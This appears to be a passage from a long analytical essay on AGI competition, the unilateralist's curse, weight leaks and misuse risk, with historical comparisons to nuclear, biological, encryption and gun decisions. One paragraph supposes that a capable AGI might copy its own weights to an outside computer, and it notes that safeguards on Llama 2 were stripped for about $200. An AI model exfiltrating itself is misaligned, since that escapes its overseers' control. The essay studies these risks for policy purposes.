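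Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The market works best against failures that are common and easy to notice, because customers can compare suppliers and switch. Customers have no way to compare two companies' chances of causing a catastrophe that has never happened, and it would be too late to switch afterwards. A business might reject an AGI that insults its customers but still buy one that has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster, because the disaster would probably hurt businesses that didn't buy it at least as much.

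Customers don't always want safeguards. Trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew, and Abliteration sells models whose main attraction is that they don't refuse requests. Most large businesses would probably insist on a reliable, monitored AGI. So the market gives companies a good reason to include some safeguards, but it is much less likely to make them add an expensive one against a rare catastrophe.

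### When the danger itself slows the race

Another reason for rivals to show restraint is that a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, there is no danger as long as neither firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. Once either firm passes that point, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

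The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. The result depends on how the disaster rate *h* compares with two limits:

- If *h* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- If *h* is between the limits, they may either race or pace.
- If *h* > (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is no longer in both firms' interests.

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is how quickly a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves, and *β* is how quickly they shrink as its rival's improves. (The disaster rate normally rises during a race, so *h* is the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

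Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1. The limits are then 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, for both firms, the extra profit from racing is worth the danger. Above 1, the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because there is no danger until the rival overtakes it.

In the middle range, the firms' expectations decide what happens. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both prefer to pace, but neither wants to do it alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to deter a profit-maximising firm. If each firm expects the other to match its restraint, they can pace indefinitely without a contract.

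This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which labs race even with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when a rival does and speed up again if it cheats, so each has something to gain by being careful.

The hopeful result may not hold if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because the firms may keep racing if waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime. The result also depends on the firms agreeing that the danger is high. A firm that estimates the disaster rate at 0.3 when it is really 1.2 would race, and a more worried rival might then have to decide whether to keep up. A disaster rate low enough to make racing profitable could still be far too high for everyone else, since the firms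 count only their own profits.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden until deployment, which makes restraint harder. A firm can then build up a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle range pacing may work only if the delay is short. A race is also always possible, however great the danger, because each firm may expect the other to be racing in secret.

Firms that compete repeatedly can use information about a rival to check that it is keeping its side of a bargain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model make one choice and can't respond, so knowing a rival's position only helps a team judge how much safety to give up. AI companies usually compete repeatedly, but they might act like those teams if they thought the next AI system would decide the race for good.

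### May rivals legally agree to slow down?

The most direct way out of a race is an agreement, and several companies say they would like one. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

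On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that companies didn't need to wait for one.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His worry is reasonable, because a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and customers who have to wait three years for a better model are worse off if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

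Whether antitrust law allows an agreement between companies probably depends heavily on what they agree to do. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to run the same safety tests before release looks like a standard. An agreement to fix prices is normally illegal whatever its purpose. A limit on how much computing power each company may spend on research is harder to classify, because it would protect the public but also delay the products that companies compete to sell. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

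Companies could avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding independently. US antitrust law mainly targets agreements, and a company may generally slow down alone or respond to what it sees a rival do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves this way. But a company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do comes close to proposing an agreement, and the subscribers' lawsuit shows how easily someone can describe such statements as a deal.

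A law that set the pace for everyone would carry less legal risk for the companies than an agreement with their competitors. It would also mean that a careful lab didn't have to slow down alone. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law, but none of them limits speed. Any limit would also need inspectors, because a lab could still improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up while the others obeyed. And an American law wouldn't bind developers in China, so American companies could still point to a rival that was free to go faster.

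## Is one willing actor enough?

A limit that binds every AI developer but one may not be enough, because a single developer can publish an AGI's weights and nobody can take them back. A single employee with a copy of the weights could do the same. When many people can each do something irreversible, whether it happens depends on the most willing of them.

### How well-meaning people reach a bad decision

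A harmful release can happen even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each release a model, but will do so only if they think it would do more good than harm. None of them knows the true value of a release, so each makes an estimate that may be too high or too low. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one will usually be too high, and one high estimate is enough for a release. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Every extra person makes it worse by adding another chance of a large overestimate.

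In their model, each of *N* actors estimates the true value *V* with a random error of their own, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that 1 is the size of a typical misjudgement. If people typically misjudge a release by $100 billion, a true value of −1 means that it would do $100 billion more harm than good. One person would then wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that somebody does is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. The formula gives these chances for other values and numbers of people:

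| True value of the release | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 74% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |

A thousand is roughly the number of accounts that have published AI models with their safeguards removed. In the model, even a thousand people will probably all hold back if the harm is large enough compared with their errors in judging it. Even a very large danger may not meet that condition, because the errors can be large too. Informed estimates of the risk from AI differ more than a hundredfold, so some of them must be badly wrong. The bottom rows are also too optimistic if wild misjudgements are more common than a bell curve implies, which seems likely in any group of a thousand people.

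Nobody in this model has a selfish reason to release the AI. Suppose a release with a true value of −1 also gave the person responsible a private gain of 1, and that each person weighed both values. Each would then go ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one of five people would release it would rise from 58% to 97%.

Repeated decisions raise the risk of release in much the same way as extra decision-makers do. If five companies each made an independent judgement every three months, there would be 20 judgements in a year. A company's successive judgements will usually resemble each other, so the risk would grow more slowly than if all 20 were independent, but each new judgement is still another chance to reverse a decision to hold back.

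### What lowers the odds

The percentages assume that people's errors are independent. People who build frontier models read the same papers and run similar tests, so they'll often make the same mistakes. If half of the variation in their errors is shared, the chance of a release at a true value of −1 falls from 58% to 41% with five people, and from 97% to 65% with twenty. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16% for a group of any size. But when such a group is wrong, there may be nobody in it who notices.

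Sharing information helps much more. If the five people with independent errors averaged their estimates and all followed the result, the chance of a mistaken release would be 1.3%, and each extra person would reduce it further. With a majority vote, the chance would be 3.1%.

The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. This won't always work, because the people who can act may not know about each other, the information may itself be dangerous to share, and discussion can't resolve every disagreement.

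Someone who can't talk to the others can still be more careful alone. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a person who could release a model should consider that, if they are the only one in favour, they may have overestimated the value of release. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four people should act only if their estimate of that value is above about 1, rather than above zero. With a true value of −1, this would cut the chance of a mistaken release from about 50% to 9%. But each person needs a rough idea of how many others could act, which someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can't really have.

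Under the last remedy, people would agree to follow a law, a vote or their best guess of how a vote would go, even when they disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because the decision would no longer automatically fall to the most optimistic person.

These rules are hard to apply to AGI. If each country follows its own law, the country most optimistic about release decides for the world. A vote among the companies able to release an AGI would leave out the billions of people it would affect. The vote might also include a company that intended to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a participant perhaps shouldn't get a vote.

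The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when everyone has to cooperate. If five companies must all join a pause for it to work, one company that underestimates the danger can make it fail.

### When acting alone is right

The obvious objection is that people who defied the majority have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably opposed the leak, so a vote would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including punishment and loyalty to friends, and that another rule favouring conformity would slow progress in almost every field.

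Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest counting the opinions of outsiders, many of whom might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. And if people in the past were far too obedient, the curse could have done some good by making them less so, but that wouldn't make it harmless now.

The objection is strongest where the majority has something to hide. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that many of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what they revealed. Their silence was therefore poor evidence about the public interest. An employee who discovers that their company is secretly running an AGI without monitoring could be in Ellsberg's position and might well be right to tell a regulator or a newspaper.

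That employee can expose the company without publishing the AGI's weights. A mistaken warning would cause the company some embarrassment and an investigation, but nobody could undo a mistaken decision to publish the weights to break the company's monopoly. The LessWrong post also makes an exception for fields that need particular caution, such as weapons technology, where it says well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. They are more than a minor factor in AI, where Z.ai and Meta both say they publish weights for the public good and may sincerely believe it.

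### People who want the harm

None of the remedies would stop someone who wants a catastrophe, because such a person hasn't misjudged the harm and would have no reason to respect a vote.

If one person in a million would use an AGI for mass murder, a random group of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person. A random group of three million has a 95% chance, and open-weight models almost certainly have more users than that. The people who can get hold of an AGI wouldn't be a random group, but we can't assume that everyone in a group of three million is harmless just because nearly all people are.

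Bostrom built a broader theory on this point in 2019. His vulnerable world hypothesis, as quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, police can't reliably stop people before they act, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and the world's population includes people with almost every conceivable motive.

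Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Bostrom calls people who would choose to destroy civilisation, even if it badly harmed them too, the "apocalyptic residual". In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe argue that some fraction of people will always be willing to do any immoral or self-defeating thing. They leave open whether the urn contains a black ball, but think it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it doesn't.

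Making destructive people rarer would help less than we might expect. If, on average, ten people in the world were willing and able to use such a technology, the chance of there being at least one would be 99.995%. If a programme against extremism halved that average to five, the chance would still be 99.3%.

The Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking, but its author had not seen a data series showing that trend. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but it is a weaker argument about AGI, because one invention could make small groups much more dangerous without a long trend beforehand. The post also warns that very unlikely, extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy,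 which is a good reason to ask how many people want to destroy things.

### The need for chaos

Psychologists have tried to measure a desire for destruction. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define the "need for chaos" as a wish for a new beginning through the destruction of the established order. They ask people how far they agree with seven statements. The mildest are probably that we need to tear down our social institutions and start over, and that life without chaos is boring. The others are about letting political institutions burn, burning society to the ground, wanting to destroy beautiful things, enjoying natural disasters abroad, and fantasising about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

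Petersen and colleagues found that people scored highest when they both craved status and felt shut out of society, especially if they felt they had personally lost status. Most people scored low, and in one of their American samples the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the seven statements to 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019. They used a statistical method to group people with similar answers.

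| Group | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos: disagree with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders: want to tear down institutions, but don't enjoy destruction | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos: answer near the middle throughout | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High chaos: agree with nearly everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Publishing an AGI would be almost suicidal if one adult in twenty really wanted to see the world burn, but some of these people probably don't mean what they ticked. Agreeing with any of the seven statements raises a person's chaos score, so anyone who agrees with whatever they read ends up in the high-chaos group. Arceneaux and colleagues found that members of the medium group in the United States and Britain tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. The researchers set most of that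 group aside. The same polling company surveyed the United States and Britain, but a different one surveyed Canada and Australia, so the higher figures in those two countries may partly reflect who was on that company's list.

An early version of the research, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, reported that up to 40% of Americans had chaotic motives to some degree. The gap between 40% and 5% is probably due largely to how strongly people must agree before researchers count them.

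*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) reports a survey of 817 German speakers in which the median answer to each of the scale's seven statements was the strongest possible disagreement. The survey excluded the few participants who failed an attention check or said they hadn't taken part seriously. The sample wasn't representative, and about two thirds were men. People with higher scores were more inclined to justify political violence and to say they would support a group that used it, but the study measured intentions and didn't follow anyone to see what they did.

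Research on political violence gives good reason to distrust such answers. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) blame inflated estimates on random answers and on questions about violence in general instead of specific acts. If one person in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, about 5% of the sample will appear to support mass murder even if nobody does. Researchers try to filter such people out with attention checks, but in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) note that there is no consensus on how to use these checks properly.

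Wording misleads careful respondents too. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had meant. Some who had endorsed "force" were thinking of legal pressure or historical struggles in other countries, and measured support for political violence fell sharply once respondents explained their answers.

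The chaos scale has a similar problem. Someone who fantasises about a natural disaster imagines nature doing the killing. Someone who used an AGI to kill most of humanity would have to decide to do it, plan it and be willing to see their own family die.

Even so, we can't conclude that nobody would do it. Britain has about 55 million adults, and 3% of them is about 1.65 million people. If one in 10,000 of those would deliberately cause a catastrophe, that is about 165 people, and if one in a million would, it is one or two. No ordinary survey could tell these rates apart, but the difference matters a great deal if millions of people can download an AGI.

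### How a careful institution loses control

An institution can make a careful decision and then lose the power to enforce it. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already saved.

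Meta meant to control who used LLaMA, but each person who received the weights could undo that by leaking them. If 1,000 people hold a file and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays private is 37%. Keeping the model on the company's own servers avoids this problem.

The company's own staff could still leak the model. Suppose each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of copying the weights and publishing them in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk is nearly 10%, and with 50 it is 0.5%. An insider might do this without malice, for example because they think the company has too much power. The unilateralist's curse applies within a company as well as between companies.

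Having fewer companies would also mean fewer people able to act, but it might not make theft less likely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would leave thieves with fewer security systems to attack and could probably spend more on protecting itself. But it would also be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to guard. With only one project, there would be no rival to make a rash release, but everyone would depend on one organisation's judgement. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

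Aguirre expects an AGI to lose its safeguards soon after it gets out, whether a company publishes it, an employee leaks it or a spy steals it. He notes that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in computing. A capable enough AGI might even copy its own weights to an outside computer, in which case no human would need to be willing to release it.

### From a willing person to a disaster

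One willing actor is enough to release an unrestricted AGI, but for a disaster to follow, someone malicious or careless enough to cause one must obtain both the AGI and the machines needed to run it. The AGI must also be able to do something that nobody is ready to stop, and the damage must be done before anyone can react.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose three million people can download an AGI, and one in a million wants to use it for mass murder. The chance that at least one of them does is 95%. If only one in ten would-be attackers could get the machines and carry out a plan, and defences would stop nine attempts out of ten, the chance of a successful attack would be about 3%. If the AGI were cheap to run and could do the planning itself, so that every would-be attacker could make a serious attempt, the chance would be 26% with the same defences. If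 the defences also failed every time, it would be 95%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a successful attack can be unlikely even when someone almost certainly wants to carry one out, and that an AGI could make it much more likely by supplying the skill that most would-be attackers lack.

Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a world in which most of these conditions hold. In it, a very large number of people become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal's reasons were that small teams with far fewer resources follow close behind large organisations, that AI researchers share their work freely, and that companies couldn't protect their software from a determined thief. If individuals could also afford much more computing power, and unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI, the world could suddenly become vulnerable.

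Part of this has come true, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. But the developers close behind the leaders are large companies, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, rather than small teams. Most people would get an AGI by downloading it. Whether Bergal's world arrives therefore depends heavily on which models a few companies decide to publish, and on whether they can prevent the others from being stolen.

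The main reply to Bergal and Aguirre is that defenders would have AGI too, and probably better ones. If a company six months behind the leaders publishes an AGI, the leaders will have had something similar for six months, and they can run thousands of copies for each one that an ordinary attacker can afford. Those copies could search for flaws in software, watch for attacks and design vaccines. Bergal allows for this possibility, but worries that a safe AGI might come first and still not give defenders enough advantage.

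Aguirre accepts that AGI could help with defence, but thinks attackers would gain more. The United States already has excellent virologists and weapons experts, while a terrorist group has few or none, so giving both sides an expert AGI would mostly close the gap between them. He compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, because it could gather resources, protect itself and multiply in a world with few defences against it.

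Aguirre is right that expertise is most useful to those who lack it, but he exaggerates when he says that the release would put criminals and terrorists on an "equal footing" with governments. Governments would still have much more computing power, as well as armies, laboratories and police. The defenders' advantage also depends on which AGI is released. If a company that is behind published its model, defenders would have a more advanced one. If someone leaked the most advanced AGI, defenders would be ahead only in machines and organisation.

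Even with better systems, defenders have to succeed almost every time. If defences stop 99% of serious attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. Keeping an AGI's weights private for even a few months would therefore give defenders time to prepare and keep the number of attempts low while they did.

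## What did people do with other dangerous technologies?

People in other fields have also had to decide whether to go ahead with something that they or their critics thought might do enormous harm. The table compares eight such decisions about nuclear weapons, biology, encryption and guns.

| Case | Who decided | What risk they thought they ran | Who would have borne it | What checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
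| Trinity, the first nuclear test, 1945 | The US government and a few scientists | Almost no chance of igniting the atmosphere | Everyone | Secret calculations by the project's own scientists |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | President Truman | An arms race, which seemed better than letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first | Civilians on both sides | Advisers he could overrule |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading molecular biologists | Unknown, possibly new diseases | Laboratory workers, then the public | Colleagues, then public funders |
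| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Biologists in the field | A possible catastrophe for most life | Everyone | Colleagues and some public funders |
| PGP encryption, 1991 | Phil Zimmermann | Some criminals would hide their messages | Victims of crime | An investigation after the release |
| Printable gun, 2013 | Cody Wilson and a small group | Some people would misuse it | The public | A government order after the release |
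| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | He Jiankui and a small team | A small risk to the children's health | The children | Rules he evaded, then prison |
| Horsepox virus, published 2018 | David Evans's team and a journal | Little danger beyond what already existed | Possibly everyone | The journal's review committee |

The entries on risk are the least certain, because they rely on what the deciders said, often years later.

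### Would the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

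New calculations soon convinced Teller and his colleagues that the reaction couldn't spread. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, called such a spread "incredibly impossible" in an interview published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Just before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

According to Nautilus, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 magazine article that Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. That was the most Compton would accept, and not necessarily anyone's estimate of the risk, though people sometimes say the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance. Scientific American gives Compton's odds as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Three of the project's scientists wrote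 up the calculations in 1946, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary. They compared how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, and concluded that a runaway reaction wasn't likely. They calculated a safety margin rather than a probability, and recommended further research.

If Compton did set that limit of three in a million, it was very strict by the standards of the AI debate. The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, which is nearly 17,000 times as high, although that estimate covers all future AI advances and not a single test. Even three in a million was a lot to accept on behalf of the 2.3 billion people then alive, since it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

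Ord mainly criticizes the poor conditions under which the scientists checked the danger. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculations, and the people doing them wanted their country to have the bomb. The scientists could have asked a second team to work independently, or asked a few colleagues to make the strongest case for stopping.

A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo produced an explosion three times as large as scientists from the same laboratory had predicted. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the Trinity calculations contained a serious error, and a one-in-1,000 chance of ignition if they did. Even if the calculations looked reassuring, the overall risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported limit.

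Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But Germany had given up its attempt in 1942, and it surrendered two months before the Trinity test in July 1945. By then the US government had another reason to hurry, since it wanted to know whether the bomb worked before Truman negotiated with Stalin. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans weren't close to a bomb, is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience.

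Better information about a rival can also slow a race. Ord describes how some of the project's scientists started theoretical work on radiological weapons in 1943 because they feared Germany might use them, then stopped when further analysis suggested Germany probably wouldn't. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know each other's positions. Ord thinks news of a distant rival usually slows a race and news of a close one speeds it up.

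### The advisers Truman overruled

Two months after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed the effort. Six of the eight members present wrote that nobody should ever produce such a weapon, because its power had no natural limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

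In the same report, the advisers supported other nuclear weapons, recommending that the United States make more material for atomic bombs and develop smaller bombs for the battlefield. They argued that the country would lose little by not building the hydrogen bomb, because it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack.

The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it couldn't settle whether to build the hydrogen bomb and left the decision to him, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* describes how military leaders argued that the Soviets wouldn't hesitate to build the bomb and would see American restraint as weakness. At a January 1950 meeting, Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build it. They thought so, and he went ahead. In the Truman Library's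 *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he promised to continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The New York Review of Books notes that there had been no public debate because almost everything about the subject was secret.

It is still hard to say who was right. The advisers thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but the Soviets tested an early version in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the advisers had been basically correct. The advisers could have been wrong about Soviet progress but right that the United States could safely wait.

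Truman asked about the rival's abilities, and even a good answer would not have helped him judge the danger of the weapon. A government or company deciding about an AGI could easily do the same, asking what its rivals can do instead of how dangerous the AGI is, and expert advice about the danger would then have little effect.

Opposing the bomb also turned out to be risky. At the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to government secrets, a lawyer questioned him about signing the statement that a hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. The government had other complaints against him, but any scientist following the case could see that advice against a weapon might later count as evidence of disloyalty.

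### Biologists who stopped themselves

Biologists had more success at holding back, partly because the people who saw the danger were also the ones who would do the work.

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into bacteria, but postponed the experiment after a colleague warned that the bacteria might spread to people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. They had no legal power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

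About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk of each one, but that a few were still too dangerous. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. No new diseases appeared as a result of the research, and the agency relaxed the rules over the following years.

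The pause was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money. Nobody was selling a product yet, and waiting a few months did little more than delay some papers. The biologists would also have been among the first to catch anything they created, so they would have borne an unusually large share of the harm themselves. Critics have pointed out that the organisers left biological weapons and broader ethical questions off the agenda, and that the scientists hoped to avoid stricter rules written by outsiders.

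The more recent case concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the mirror images of those molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which called for a broad discussion of the danger and recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

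Several of these scientists had hoped to make mirror organisms. Kate Adamala worked towards mirror cells before she concluded that they could cause irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Her change of mind is better evidence of willingness to hold back than a survey answer, because she gave up her own research goal.

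But she and her colleagues gave up a goal that was still far off. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that experts think making a mirror organism would take another 10 to 30 years. Scientists can also keep studying individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicines, while the complete organism would have hardly any practical benefit. Even so, researchers were slow to stop. The first warnings about mirror life came from researchers in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019.

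No research group is publicly known to be trying to make a mirror organism. In July 2026, the United States prohibited federal funding for making one, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Scientists also disagree about how early in the research restrictions should begin. Members of the group that raised the alarm wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint isn't enough, because it's hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person once the technology became feasible.

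### People who went ahead alone

Individuals have sometimes agreed to hold back too. In March 1939, Fermi, Teller and Leo Szilard met in New York to decide whether to publish research suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish but, according to Ord, agreed to follow the majority, which was against it. Their restraint made little difference, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published its own results in March and April, an early example of the unilateralist's curse. By the end of April, German officials were holding a secret meeting on nuclear fission.

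In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann decided on his own to give away PGP, a program that encrypted messages so well that even governments would struggle to read them. He was in a hurry because a bill in the US Senate might have forced companies to give the government access to their customers' messages. Nobody was paying him, and he had missed five mortgage payments while writing the program. Officials feared that strong encryption would protect criminals and spies, and US law restricted its export as if it were a weapon. Customs investigators spent three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken that law. By the time they dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, people all over the world had copies of PGP.

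In May 2013, Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed published files for making a plastic gun on a 3D printer. Wilson acknowledged that people might use the gun to hurt others, but didn't think that was a reason to keep the files private. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take them down. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times and soon reposted them elsewhere.

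Both men believed that governments had too much control over individuals, much as Hartford and Weidmann object to companies' control over AI. Wilson was also unusually open about accepting some harm. He already expected people to misuse the gun, so better evidence that they would probably wouldn't have stopped him.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Most scientists thought this was far too risky for the children, who couldn't consent. Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. He had expected a much warmer reception. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The same year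 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans but said he would wait for official approval.

David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, worked far more openly. With some funding from a drug company, his team recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of the smallpox virus, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox isn't thought to threaten people, but critics worried that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. Evans replied that scientists already knew this was possible, and that governments needed to face that fact.

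Two leading journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after a review committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Each journal decided carefully and independently, but one acceptance was enough to make the work public.

### When the feared harm doesn't come

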